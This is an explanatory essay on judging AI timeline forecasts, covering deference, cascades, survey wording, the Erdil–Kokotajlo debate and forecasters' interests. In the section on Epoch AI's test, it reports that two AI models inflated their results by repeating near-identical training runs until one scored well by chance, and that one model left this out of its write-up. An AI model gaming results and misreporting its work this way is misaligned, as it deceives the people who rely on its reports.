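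More careful work did not consistently make forecasts earlier or later. Correcting the AI 2027 model moved its dates later, while updating the models based on the brain moved their dates earlier. An official who simply trusted the most thorough work available would have planned in 2020 for a date around 2050, and in 2025 for a date between 2027 and 2032.

Some forecasts much cruder than Cotra's may turn out to be more accurate. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, used simple comparisons between computers and the brain to predict AGI in the late 2020s. If the AI Futures Project is right about the next few years, both forecasts will have been decades more accurate than Cotra's, with a small fraction of the work. But the roboticist Hans Moravec made the same kind of comparison in 1988, and he expected AGI in 2010.

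## Agreement and disagreement among forecasters

Someone who heard both Kurzweil and Legg predict AGI in the late 2020s might have felt much surer of the date than if they had heard only one of them. How much surer they should have felt depends on why the two men agreed.

### What a second forecaster adds

In the earlier example, a forecaster with a likelihood ratio of three said that AI would take over AI research by the end of 2028, and a reader raised their probability for that claim from 10% to 25%. Suppose that forecaster is named Ana, and that Bea, who is equally good at forecasting, now makes the same claim.

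If Bea reached the same forecast separately and from other evidence, the reader multiplies his odds by three again, from 3:9 to 9:9, which is 50%. But if Bea read Ana's forecast and repeated it, she would have done so whether it was true or false. Her agreement therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the reader should stay at 25%.

Most real forecasters partly copy others and partly judge for themselves. Suppose Bea copies Ana half the time and otherwise judges for herself, and that either of them, judging alone, would make 60% of the true claims and 20% of the false ones. Bea will then repeat 80% of Ana's true claims and 60% of her false ones. That ratio is about 1.33, so Bea's agreement raises the reader's probability that a claim is true from 25% to only about 31%.

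If Bea declines to make the claim, though, she can't be copying, so the reader should lower his probability to about 14%, just as he would if she were fully independent. Disagreement from a famous forecaster's colleagues is therefore stronger evidence than their agreement.

In Goldman's extreme case, a guru's followers can't tell his truths from his errors, so their agreement adds no evidence, however many of them there are. But a follower who can catch some of the errors does add evidence. Suppose Bea never has an idea of her own and repeats all of Ana's true claims, but rejects half of the false ones. She depends on Ana completely, yet she is twice as likely to repeat a true claim as a false one (a ratio of 2), so her agreement raises the reader's confidence in a claim from 25% to 40%. Whether one forecaster would have noticed the other's errors therefore matters more than whether they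 know each other.

### Where forecasters get their numbers

In November 2026 several well-known people moved their forecast dates earlier within two weeks. In their update, Lifland and colleagues all came to expect AI able to take over AI research in 2027. Three days later the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he now expected superintelligence by 2030, though earlier in the year he would have said it was at least most of a decade away. Mowshowitz then collected these and other revisions, including new predictions by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, and described them as responses to METR's report on Anthropic.

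Much of this agreement depends on one estimate, though a newspaper reader could easily count it as three or four authorities reaching the same conclusion. METR put Anthropic's speed-up at about 1.9 times, but according to Lifland and colleagues, METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3. If the true figure is 1.3 and AI causes 80% of the extra speed, AI alone is making progress about 1.24 times as fast, rather than the 1.7 times implied by METR's estimate, and everyone who relied on that estimate is too early for the same reason.

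Patel did more than repeat other people's views, since he also cited AI's progress in mathematics and had spent months debating the question. But he thanked Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, for working with him on significant parts of the essay, so his agreement with Larsen's colleagues is weaker evidence for their views than it appears.

Forecasters can share a model as well as data. Davidson and Epoch AI, for example, set their computing requirements in the same way as Cotra. Forecasters can also share an employer, and so see the same internal results. Even so, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, RAND's review, notes that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Agreement among such people is some evidence that they have interpreted the data correctly, but not that the data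 are accurate.

One forecaster's estimate sometimes reflects another's judgement. In August 2026 Kokotajlo estimated how long the extra speed that AI gives programmers was taking to double. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested about three and a half months, after a correction for one unusually strong model, but Kokotajlo chose five months. Lifland and colleagues explained that he was partly deferring to Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, who felt that the doubling was slower. His simple calculation needed about 4.2 doublings, so this choice made his date about six months later. Treating Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates as two separate opinions therefore counts some of Lifland's hunch twice.

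Forecasters can influence one another's timelines. AI Futures Project's history of Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts records that Lifland's median moved from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024. Lifland had forgotten exactly why, but thought it was at least partly because he had spent a lot of time around people with shorter timelines. Three years earlier, he had deliberately given less weight to such people's views because those who work on AI safety tend to be people who expect AI soon. In February 2025, Kokotajlo moved his forecast from 2027 to 2028, mainly because Lifland and Jurkovic's list of gaps had convinced him.

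The two men's median forecasts were 31 years apart in 2021 and three years apart by April 2025. People who exchange arguments and watch the same events should move closer together, so this isn't a sign that anything went wrong. But an outsider can't tell how much of the movement came from evidence and how much from social influence, and apparently Lifland can't either.

### Whom people defer to

Clarke suspected in 2022 that everyone was treating everyone else's forecast date as an independent opinion, when the dates all came from "the same (e.g.) ten people". He worried that people would become too sure of a date because they kept hearing it, and that groups of friends would settle on one for no good reason.

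To try to find out who the ten were, Clarke (2023), *Deference on AI timelines*, surveyed 91 users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, two sites where people discuss AI risk at length. They named the people they deferred to most, second-most and third-most. The most common answers were "myself" and Ajeya Cotra, each given at least twice as often as any of the rest. Kokotajlo, Christiano, Holden Karnofsky and the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky came next.

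That list is already short, and the views of some people on it are barely independent. Clarke grouped Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano together because their views depended on similar assumptions. A serious mistake in Cotra's report on biological anchors could have skewed all three views, and a respondent who relied on them may still have felt that he had consulted widely.

The survey can't show how common deference is, since anyone could answer it and it didn't measure how much weight respondents gave to each person. It probably understates deference. Clarke suspected that some of the less popular people named were deferring to the more popular ones. One commenter suggested retitling the results "Who do people claim to defer to?" because respondents might not like to admit, even to themselves, that they had no view of their own.

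Clarke was surprised by how much influence one person might have just by talking to a lot of people about timelines. Cotra still has a good deal of influence, and she now works at METR, whose report led many forecasters to change their dates in November 2026.

### How a cascade forms

A group can settle on a wrong answer even if everyone behaves sensibly. Suppose several officials must announce in turn whether AGI will come soon or late. They start with no opinion on the question, and each has a private hint that is right two times in three.

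The first official announces what his hint suggests. If the second official's hint agrees, she says the same. If it doesn't, the evidence is evenly balanced, and she goes with her own hint. Suppose both have said "soon" and the third official's hint suggests "late". He has two hints against one, so he should say "soon". The fourth knows that the third would have said "soon" whatever his hint was, so she learns nothing from his answer and should also follow the first two, even if her own hint suggests "late". Everyone after her will say "soon" for the same reason.

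The first two officials are both right 4/9 of the time and both wrong 1/9 of the time. Otherwise their hints cancel out and the process starts again with the next two. The line is therefore four times as likely to agree on the right answer as on the wrong one, so it is right 80% of the time, which is better than one official alone. But a line of a hundred does no better than 80%, because nearly all the hints stay hidden. If 101 officials each announced only their own hint and took a majority vote, the majority would be right more than 99.9% of the time.

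Emrik, commenting on Clarke's earlier post, quoted the economists Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt, who found that such cascades formed consistently in the laboratory. Some began with early hints that happened to be misleading and continued even after better hints arrived.

AI forecasters usually give probabilities instead of just saying "soon" or "late", which helps listeners notice new information. If a forecaster says 50% after everyone before her has said 60%, her listeners can tell that she knows something they don't. But they can only work out what it is if they know how much of the 50% comes from her own evidence rather than from the earlier forecasts.

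For this reason Clarke advised people to say whom they are deferring to, and to ask the same of anyone who gives them a date. In one of his suggested answers, the speaker says they are simply following Cotra, who seems to have thought about the question more than anyone else. That answer is much more useful than "median 2040", because a listener who has already read Cotra will know they have heard nothing new.

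Emrik suggested keeping two figures, an independent impression and a view that takes account of other people's. He admitted that this is hard because each influences the other. Another forecaster described the same difficulty in a footnote under *Broad timelines*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, because his own views came from talking to so many people. To avoid cascades, he usually publishes odds close to the view he holds before deferring. Deferring makes his median somewhat later but also raises his probability that AI arrives very soon.

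People who act on a forecast should generally use the figure they reach after deferring, while people who report it to others should give both that figure and the one they would have reached on their own. For instance, an official writing a briefing could attribute the figure of 30% by 2030 to a particular forecaster and add that she would have said 10%, based on her own experience of government software projects.

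### The case for pooling anyway

Readers still have reason to consider the crowd's forecasts rather than rely only on their own judgment. The error of an average forecast is never larger than the average error of the individual forecasts, and it is often much smaller. Suppose four forecasters predict that a milestone will arrive in 2027, 2029, 2034 and 2042, for an average of 2033. If it arrives in 2032, their forecasts are off by five, three, two and ten years, or five years on average, while the average forecast is off by one.

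If it arrives in 2026, however, all four forecasts were too late. Their average is off by seven years, and two of the four were closer. Averaging cancels errors only when some forecasts are too early and others too late.

In the AI Digest survey, the median forecast was very close for FrontierMath but far too low for revenue. Averaging the forecasts of the superforecasters, the public and the AI experts whom Todd compared would not have helped, since all three groups expected slower progress than occurred. Adding forecasts from company leaders would have helped, since they mostly expected slightly faster progress than occurred.

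A pool of forecasters needs people who are likely to make different mistakes, which is harder to arrange than a large number of people. But even a mediocre pool will beat most individuals, and most readers should assume it will beat them too. A reader's own hunch usually comes from the same news and the same few forecasters as everyone else's, without the benefit of averaging.

### Surveys of researchers

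A survey seems like the best way to find out what experts agree on, because it reaches thousands of people, most of whom don't blog about timelines. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* received answers from 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. Its questions were nearly identical to those in Grace's surveys of 2016 and 2022. In early 2026, RAND's reviewers still considered the 2023 survey the most recent large one of its kind.

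About 15% of the invited researchers answered. The organisers checked for bias and found that most groups had responded at similar rates. This is reassuring, but it can't show whether the other 85% would have given different dates.

The answers also depend heavily on the question. Researchers gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but they didn't give the same chance of machines being able to take over every occupation until 2116. RAND's review attributes the 69-year gap to the later milestone also requiring businesses to adopt the technology. But the question was about when occupations would become fully automatable, and an occupation is presumably made up of tasks. It seems likelier that many researchers had no settled view and that the two wordings led them to imagine different things.

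Even with the same definition, the framing of the question can shift the dates by 10 to 15 years, according to the same review. For example, organisers can ask for the year by which something is 50% likely, or for its probability by a given year. The 2047 date was 13 years earlier than the one from the 2022 survey. Much of that change probably reflects what researchers learned from ChatGPT, but framing alone can cause a shift that large.

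Wording matters at least as much when the question is about probabilities. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, a critique from November 2025, cites an experiment in which the institute asked people how likely human extinction was by 2100. When they answered as a percentage, the median was 5%. When they answered as "1 in X" and saw examples of other unlikely events, the median was about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. Both numbers mostly reflect how the question was asked, so neither is a reliable measure of what people think.

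After critics complained, the institute also corrected how it had described one of its panel's forecasts. It had reported that experts gave a 23% chance to rapid AI progress by 2030. As the discussion under *Introducing LEAP* records, panellists had instead predicted what share of the panel would say in 2030 that progress had been rapid. A panellist who was certain that progress would be slow, but who expected 23% of the panel to call it rapid, would also have answered 23%.

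"Researchers expect human-level AI in 2047" leaves out that the same researchers gave it a 10% chance by 2027, which was only about four years away when they answered. A median also doesn't show whether people agree with one another. The median is 2047 if 50 researchers all say 2047, but it is also 2047 if 24 say 2032, two say 2047 and 24 say 2090.

A survey median is a poor measure of consensus about a date, but a survey can still show whether a view is common. In November 2026, for example, Sandle reported a newer survey (*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*) in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. People with very different dates in mind could agree on that.

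### Erdil and Kokotajlo

*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), published on 27 November, is a conversation between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, who by then worked at Google DeepMind. They disagreed about how likely it was that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development, would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Patel put Erdil's probability at around 20% and Kokotajlo's at more than 50%. Erdil himself said 10% to 20% over the next three years.

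Erdil traced the difference to the software-only singularity, the idea that AI could keep improving itself with a fixed number of chips and no new data from the outside world. A company's AI would find ways to get more out of the same chips, which would produce a better AI, which would find more ways. How long this can continue depends on the size of each successive improvement. If each is 80% as large as the one before, they add up to only five times the first. If each is 110% as large, they keep growing until something else stops them. People who believe in the singularity expect the process to run long enough to produce perhaps ten years of progress in six months.

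Erdil said the evidence was too weak to make this likely, though he didn't call it impossible. Kokotajlo thought it slightly more likely than not that AI research would be fully automated in 2027, and that progress would then probably accelerate a lot. He expected today's weaknesses, such as AI's need for far more data than people need, to disappear fairly quickly after that.

A probability of 20% is odds of 1:4, and 50% is odds of 1:1. A single piece of evidence four times as likely with an explosion coming as without one would therefore move Erdil from 20% to 50%. Both men agreed that the gap was not huge and that society needed a sensible plan either way. Patel had expected a debate and was surprised by how much they agreed.

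They disagree much more about what happens if there is no explosion soon. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. Neither holds the most extreme view among informed forecasters. Eleven days earlier, in Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, Christiano had given a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slowed down. Erdil said he disagreed with Christiano about the same idea.

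A regular listener to Patel's podcast would have heard from all three men, and from Patel himself, in about two weeks. Listening to the podcast is a better way to learn the arguments than to judge how many experts hold each view, because one person chose the guests.

### Two findings that pull apart

Two pieces of research from autumn 2026 seem to support opposite sides. One concerns pretraining, the first stage of training a language model, in which the model learns to predict text. Researchers measure the model's errors on text it has not seen and call the result the loss, so a lower loss means better predictions.

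Pachocki (2026) published the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed 13 of these losses for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, all measured on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

The other finding, published six weeks earlier by Epoch AI, comes from *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). Owen and Bye asked two leading models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a new training technique, and gave each 3,000 hours on a specialised chip. They compared the results with a technique that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen, in which an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes. Sol's technique achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement,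 after Owen and Bye adjusted for its slower training. Fable 5's technique achieved no real improvement.

Both models also made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs until one scored well by chance. Sol did not mention this in its write-up. Two newer models, which had apparently memorised the human paper, still did not match its result. Owen and Bye concluded that AI was far from automating AI research, but added that progress had been exceptionally fast.

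These findings could support the headlines "AI progress speeds up sevenfold" and "AI can't do AI research", and both would be roughly true because the findings are about different things. OpenAI's loss reflects everything the company does, including its chips, its data and the work of its human researchers. Epoch AI tested whether a model could complete a research project alone. A company could move much faster by using AI to write code and run experiments, long before any AI could replace its researchers.

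Each finding also has a weakness that favours the other side. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw argued that OpenAI had struggled with pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. Around March 2026, close to when the trend bends, OpenAI's Greg Brockman described a new model as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If gw's explanation is right, ordinary human work produced much of the jump, and the faster pace may not last. gw didn't claim to know it was true, but thought METR should have included it as the baseline explanation.

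In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), Mowshowitz noted that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years apart. The later model was far more capable, so most of that progress must have come from something other than lower loss. Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve in reply to OpenAI's in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He explains that the loss doesn't reflect the second stage of training, which teaches models to solve science problems and write code, among other things. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader indexes of AI's abilities don't show the break in trend seen in the loss. METR's researchers have suggested a reason for the mismatch, which they call a hypothesis.

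Epoch AI's test involved a single technique, and newer models had replaced both models it tested by the time the results came out. The comparison was also hard, because the human paper was worth choosing only once it had succeeded. Many human teams with the same 3,000 hours would probably not have matched it either.

### What a layperson can conclude

Non-specialists can't determine whether the software-only singularity is real, but they can see that neither finding settles the question. The fall in loss fits Kokotajlo's view somewhat better than Erdil's, while the failed inventions somewhat favor Erdil's. Readers who change their minds sharply after either finding are probably reacting to whichever one they happened to see.

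A non-specialist can also see that Epoch AI's evidence is closer to Kokotajlo's claim. His forecast depends on AI doing research without people, and Epoch AI tested whether it can. Owen and Bye plan to repeat and expand the test. If a model matches a human technique it has never seen, the result will be easy to understand and hard to explain as a catch-up in pretraining.

Until then, someone with no view of their own could reasonably choose a figure between Erdil's and Kokotajlo's, such as 35%. They needn't treat 20% and 50% as limits, since both men have spent years on AI, and people who think the idea is silly rarely do that. But they would need a good reason to say 1% or 95%, because two people who know far more than they do have looked at much the same evidence and neither is nearly that sure.

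Events won't quickly show which forecaster the reader should have believed. Erdil puts the chance of reaching 2029 without an intelligence explosion at 80% and Kokotajlo puts it at 50%, so that outcome would favour Erdil by only 1.6 to one. An intelligence explosion before then would favour Kokotajlo by 2.5 to one. Anyone can check Erdil's predictions for 2027 that AI will be able to beat any video game on the online shop Steam, and that robots will be able to do simple physical jobs, such as folding laundry, at about human speed. If these come true, the reader will learn little about which forecaster to trust, because Kokotajlo expects even more. If AI is still getting stuck in video games at the end of 2027, both will have been too optimistic, Kokotajlo by much more.

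## Forecasters with a stake in the outcome

Knowing a forecaster's interests is not enough to predict what they will say about timelines, even though a suspicious reader could find a motive for almost any forecast. Ege Erdil works for Google DeepMind, which sells AI, but he expects full automation much later than Demis Hassabis, who co-founded the company, expects human-level AI. Daniel Kokotajlo runs a group that campaigns for a slowdown, but in 2025 he moved his dates later, which made his warnings sound less urgent.

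### Money, status, advocacy and selection

An interest is a reason to make a claim whether or not the claim is true, and the most obvious kind is financial. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public and describing a potential market of $30 trillion. Investors will pay more for those shares if they think very powerful AI is close.

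A forecaster who is famous for predicting a particular date may also find it embarrassing to abandon. Advocates who want a government to act on a danger have a reason to make it sound near. Lifland and colleagues published their November 2026 forecast and their call for a pause in the same post.

Selection is different because it can distort a group's opinion even if every member is honest. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he left biology for AI in 2014 because recent progress had convinced him that AI would become the best way to speed up medical research. Biologists who saw the same progress and were unimpressed mostly stayed in biology, and people don't ask them for AI timelines.

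Suppose 100 of 1,000 able graduates expect AGI within 15 years. If 40% of those 100 go into AI, but only 2% of the other 900 do, the field gains 40 people who expect AGI within that time and 18 who don't. About 69% of the new members expect it, compared with 10% of all 1,000 graduates.

Selection can explain what forecasters believed when they joined, but not why they later changed their minds. A reader worried about selection should therefore give more weight to how forecasters revise their timelines than to the dates they predict.

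### How much to discount

A claim is not evidence if the speaker would make it whether or not it was true. Suppose a chief executive says "AGI by 2028" three times out of four regardless of what he believes, because it helps him raise money, and otherwise gives his honest judgement. When he is honest, he says it in 60% of the cases where it is true and 20% of the cases where it is false, like the forecasters in the earlier examples. Overall, he says it in 90% of the true cases and 80% of the false ones. A reader who gave AGI by 2028 a 10% chance before hearing him should raise that to about 11%.

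If the same man says that AGI will *not* come by 2028, he must be giving his honest judgement. The reader should lower his estimate from 10% to about 5%, as he would for a forecaster with nothing to gain. A claim against the speaker's interest therefore deserves as much weight as a neutral person's claim, but usually no more. It deserves more only if making it would hurt the speaker so much that he would have to be unusually sure to make it.

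However greedy the executive is, his prediction of AGI by 2028 should not lower the reader's estimate below 10%. That would be the anti-deference Geoffrey Miller warned about.

### Anthropic's prediction

In March 2025 Anthropic published a summary of the AI policy advice it had sent to the White House. The company wrote that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027." Such systems would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and use a computer in all the ways a person can. They would work through complex tasks for hours, days or weeks, and control laboratory equipment and robots.

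The company's wording varied. The summary attributed the expectation to an essay by Amodei, but he had written only that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 and might take much longer. In the full submission, Anthropic (2025) said that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027", but also that it "will be built during this Administration", that is, by January 2029.

In the submission, Anthropic also asked for a national target of 50 extra gigawatts of power for AI by 2027. It wanted officials to find every task in which federal employees process text, images, audio or video, and to give them AI for it. Anthropic sells AI that does such work, and an early date makes the requests sound more urgent. But it also argued that developers like itself should have to test their systems if evidence showed critical risks to national security, which would cost it money. Readers can see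 that Anthropic had a motive to give an early date, but they can't tell whether it would have given a later date without that motive.

Ryan Greenblatt took a more useful approach in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* (Redwood Research, November 2025). He worked out what Anthropic's prediction implied, and concluded that powerful AI should be able to do three things with almost no human help: AI research, the remote work of most scientific laboratories and companies, and the vast majority of office jobs that people can do remotely. The prediction would be false if AI clearly could not do any of these by the start of July 2027.

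Greenblatt assumed Anthropic meant a probability of about 50%, and put his own at about 6%. To show why, he worked backwards from powerful AI arriving in March 2027. On that timeline, AI would need to make research engineers almost three times as fast by June 2026 and five times as fast by September, and replace them almost completely by December. Greenblatt expected AI to make them only 1.75 times as fast by the end of 2026. METR's trend pointed to AI completing 16-hour tasks about half the time by then, which is far short of replacing an engineer.

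His employer studies how to keep AI under control, which seems more urgent if powerful AI is near. He was sceptical even though a cynic would expect his job to bias him towards short timelines.

If the prediction fails, the result will favour Greenblatt over Anthropic by only 94 to 50, or about 1.9 to one. If it comes true, the result will favour Anthropic by 50 to 6, or more than eight to one. Greenblatt accepted that one failure would not discredit the company, but thought it very important that people who had made the prediction admit the failure.

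As of early December 2026, his deadline is still about seven months away. AI can now prove famous unsolved theorems, which was part of Amodei's description, but it has not replaced AI researchers. Even Lifland and colleagues did not expect AI to be able to replace them until 2027, and Greenblatt's version of powerful AI is somewhat more capable than that. Anthropic's forecast will probably prove too early, though perhaps by only a year or two.

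The intermediate signs are mixed. Kokotajlo's August estimate of how much AI speeds up programmers was close to what Greenblatt had expected. The figure from Anthropic's staff was much closer to what the company's prediction required, but the staff also have a stake in the outcome. Greenblatt had also expected AI companies' revenue to reach about $100 billion a year by early 2027, and OpenAI and Anthropic alone passed that figure in July 2026. In April, he had already raised his probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a little under 30% in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*.

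It is unclear how firmly Anthropic held its prediction. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* guessed that it was a "slightly stale 'company line'" that nobody had officially withdrawn. In February 2026 Amodei told Patel that the technology had advanced about as he expected, give or take a year or two, which is a wider margin than the prediction's own window of about six months.

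Patel also asked why Anthropic didn't buy far more computing power if powerful AI was so close. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei replied that he was confident about the technology but less certain when it would bring in money, and that even a slight miscalculation could ruin the company. A company's spending is usually better evidence of its leaders' beliefs than their statements are, but an executive who is 80% sure of a boom may still refuse to buy chips that would bankrupt the company if the boom didn't come. Anthropic's caution is therefore compatible with a sincere prediction, though not with near-certainty about revenue.

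Todd's comparison showed that readers who dismissed such predictions in spring 2025 because of who made them would have done badly over the following 18 months. Taking every date literally would also have been a mistake. In March 2025 Amodei expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and Greenblatt judged that this had not happened on time.

The people with the most to gain from early dates also see unreleased models and internal results, so a reader who ignores everyone with a stake is left with people who know less. Asking for evidence that someone else has examined, such as METR's report on Anthropic, works better than relying on company leaders' statements alone, as von der Leyen's staff did.

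### *AI 2027* as a funding pitch

Some critics think *AI 2027* helps the companies it warns about. In the story, OpenBrain, the first company to automate AI research, pulls away from everyone else, which would appeal to its investors. The race with China makes OpenBrain's success a matter of national security. In the ending where OpenBrain slows down, the president effectively shuts down the AGI projects of five trailing American companies and sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain. The Chinese AI is untrustworthy in both endings, while the American one can turn out well.

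People usually reply that when Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, which he no longer trusted to act responsibly. He expected the refusal to cost him shares that, by his account, made up about 85% of his family's wealth. After a public outcry, OpenAI said it would let former staff keep their shares, but he could not have counted on that when he refused.

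This is strong evidence that he is sincere, because someone who invented a danger to enrich AI companies would be very unlikely to give up most of his money to be free to criticise one. It is much weaker evidence that he is right, since people have made larger sacrifices for false beliefs.

A forecaster's sincerity still affects how far a reader should move. Suppose the reader thought there was a 40% chance that Kokotajlo would predict early AI regardless of the evidence, and otherwise considered him as good as the forecasters in the earlier examples. The prediction would raise the reader's probability of early AI from 10% to about 14%. If the refusal removes that suspicion completely, the same prediction should raise it to 25%. The reader still has to decide how much weight Kokotajlo's knowledge deserves.

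The reply also doesn't fully answer the critics. A sincere warning can attract investors even if its author didn't intend it to. Someone who leaves a company over safety can also still share most of its staff's beliefs, such as that whoever has the most computing power will win. However, Kokotajlo cannot have got his early dates from working at OpenAI, because his median was already around 2030 at the end of 2020, well before he worked there.

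He has other interests now. He is famous for predicting that AI will come soon, and his organisation would find it harder to get attention if people stopped believing this. The later dates that he and Lifland published in 2025 went against those interests and led to mocking headlines, so they deserve full weight. Readers have more reason to look at the evidence behind the earlier dates published in 2026, because those dates served his interests.

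### Sceptics have interests too

An academic who has argued for years that language models are a dead end would lose face if one automated her field. Columnists who call AI a bubble attract readers who enjoy hearing it. Another article in which Gary Marcus says that current methods will fail gives little new evidence by itself, and neither does another optimistic interview with a chief executive. It would be stronger evidence if Marcus announced that current methods were about to succeed.

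Non-specialists may miss a forecaster's interest in protecting a reputation or promoting a cause, because it usually involves less money. But a professor can care about her reputation as much as an executive cares about his shares. The campaigners who dismissed company leaders' dates as marketing also had a cause to promote.

### The charge of "regulatory capture"

Regulatory capture happens when companies shape the rules meant to restrain them into rules that protect them, often from smaller rivals. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on technology, has accused Anthropic of it for over a year. In October 2025 he said the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, called the attack "perplexing" (The Decoder,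 *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

The idea was popular in the Trump administration. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, recalls a speech Vance gave in Paris in February 2025. Vance suggested that AI companies asking for regulation might simply want to crush future competitors. Many Trump officials at the time thought people greatly exaggerated what AI could do, and by focusing on the companies' motives, they avoided having to check whether that was true.

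On 30 November 2026 Amodei proposed a law to regulate the most advanced AI and slow its development. Sacks called the plan regulatory capture. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Sacks argued big companies could absorb the fixed costs of compliance, but the many businesses making small custom models could not.

This is a serious argument about the law, and people can check parts of it. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports Sacks's complaint about a proposed cutoff of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, about a hundredth of the computing used to train leading models. If a chip does 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent, reaching the cutoff would take about seven million chip-hours and cost about $14 million. A well-funded start-up could afford that, but most businesses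 adapting an existing model would spend far less. Whether the law would cover them depends largely on whether it counts the computing someone else used to train the original model.

Fortune (2026) reported in August that Amodei answered such charges by saying that everything depends on what the regulation contains. He said Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow down the leading companies. Lawfare also notes that he has repeatedly called for reducing the burden on smaller ones. If the cutoff did impose heavy costs on developers far behind the leaders, it would fit badly with those calls and lend some support to Sacks's criticism.

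But in September, Amodei also wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Fixed costs have no bearing on whether this is true, but METR's October estimate and Tadepalli's objection to it do. Whether a law would unfairly favor Anthropic is a separate question from whether AI is advancing so dangerously fast that a law is needed.

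Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) quotes the companies' warnings and adds only that perhaps they want "to cement their market position and block new competitors." That may be their motive, but knowing it would not tell readers how fast AI is improving.

The same argument can be made against Sacks. As a venture capitalist, he invests in start-ups, so he has a reason to oppose rules that burden them and to say that concern about AI "is becoming a panic", as he told CBS News in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. His motive does not change the cost of reaching the cutoff either.

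In September Sacks had proposed a better test of sincerity when he told the companies to slow down by themselves and stop asking for anything in return (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Anthropic has since done a little of this by pushing back releases and delaying the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. But in November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as the year before. Even if Anthropic had stopped all work for six weeks, working at 1.9 times its old pace for the rest of the year would still average out to about 1.7 times that pace.

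That looks bad for Anthropic, but it is weak evidence that Amodei doesn't believe his own warnings. A company that thinks the race is dangerous may keep racing if it expects rivals to carry on without it, and may want a law for that reason. But a company that only wanted protection from competitors would behave much the same way.

### What interest alone can tell a reader

A claim from someone with a stake in the outcome is weaker evidence than the same claim from a neutral person with the same knowledge. The reader can also guess from the stake which way any error is likely to go, and so which facts the speaker may have left out. He should ask what would delay the products of a company that is about to sell shares, or what evidence of slower progress a campaigner for a pause may have omitted.

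A forecaster's stake in the outcome is also a good reason not to let them make the decision. A judge steps aside from her brother's trial even if everyone expects her to be fair. Similarly, Karpf was willing to suppose that Amodei's concern was genuine, but still objected to letting the AI industry regulate itself.

Readers cannot infer from a forecaster's stake that a claim is false, or how many years to add to a date. For that they need a record of how earlier predictions turned out. Over Todd's 18 months, things that company leaders promised within six months tended to take between one and three times as long as promised. Applied to Hassabis's statement in October 2026 that human-level AI was two to three years away, this would give a range from late 2028 to late 2035. Extending a rule about short-term predictions that far is risky, but the rule is at least based on past results rather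 than a guess about Hassabis's motives.

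## Making policy on a forecast one cannot check

An official who expects human-level AI between late 2028 and late 2035 has to decide whether to act before she knows which end of the range is right, because many possible government responses take years. She has to base that decision on a forecast that nobody in her ministry can check.

### Believing too much and too little

American officials may have believed early dates for AI too readily when they restricted exports of advanced chips to China. In *Broad timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord writes that White House officials considered the risk that China would respond by building up its own chip industry, but that they were focused on AI arriving soon. China will have had about six years to catch up if AI arrives in 2028, but 13 if it arrives in 2035, and Ord thinks the controls may well have backfired by then. Nobody knows yet whether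 he is right, but an official who has already settled on the early date has little reason to consider how the controls would work out if AI came later.

Haste can also produce bad rules. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, RAND's review, warns of compliance costs that big companies can bear but start-ups can't, and of rules that discourage research. These harms are easy to overlook because nobody can count the inventions they prevent.

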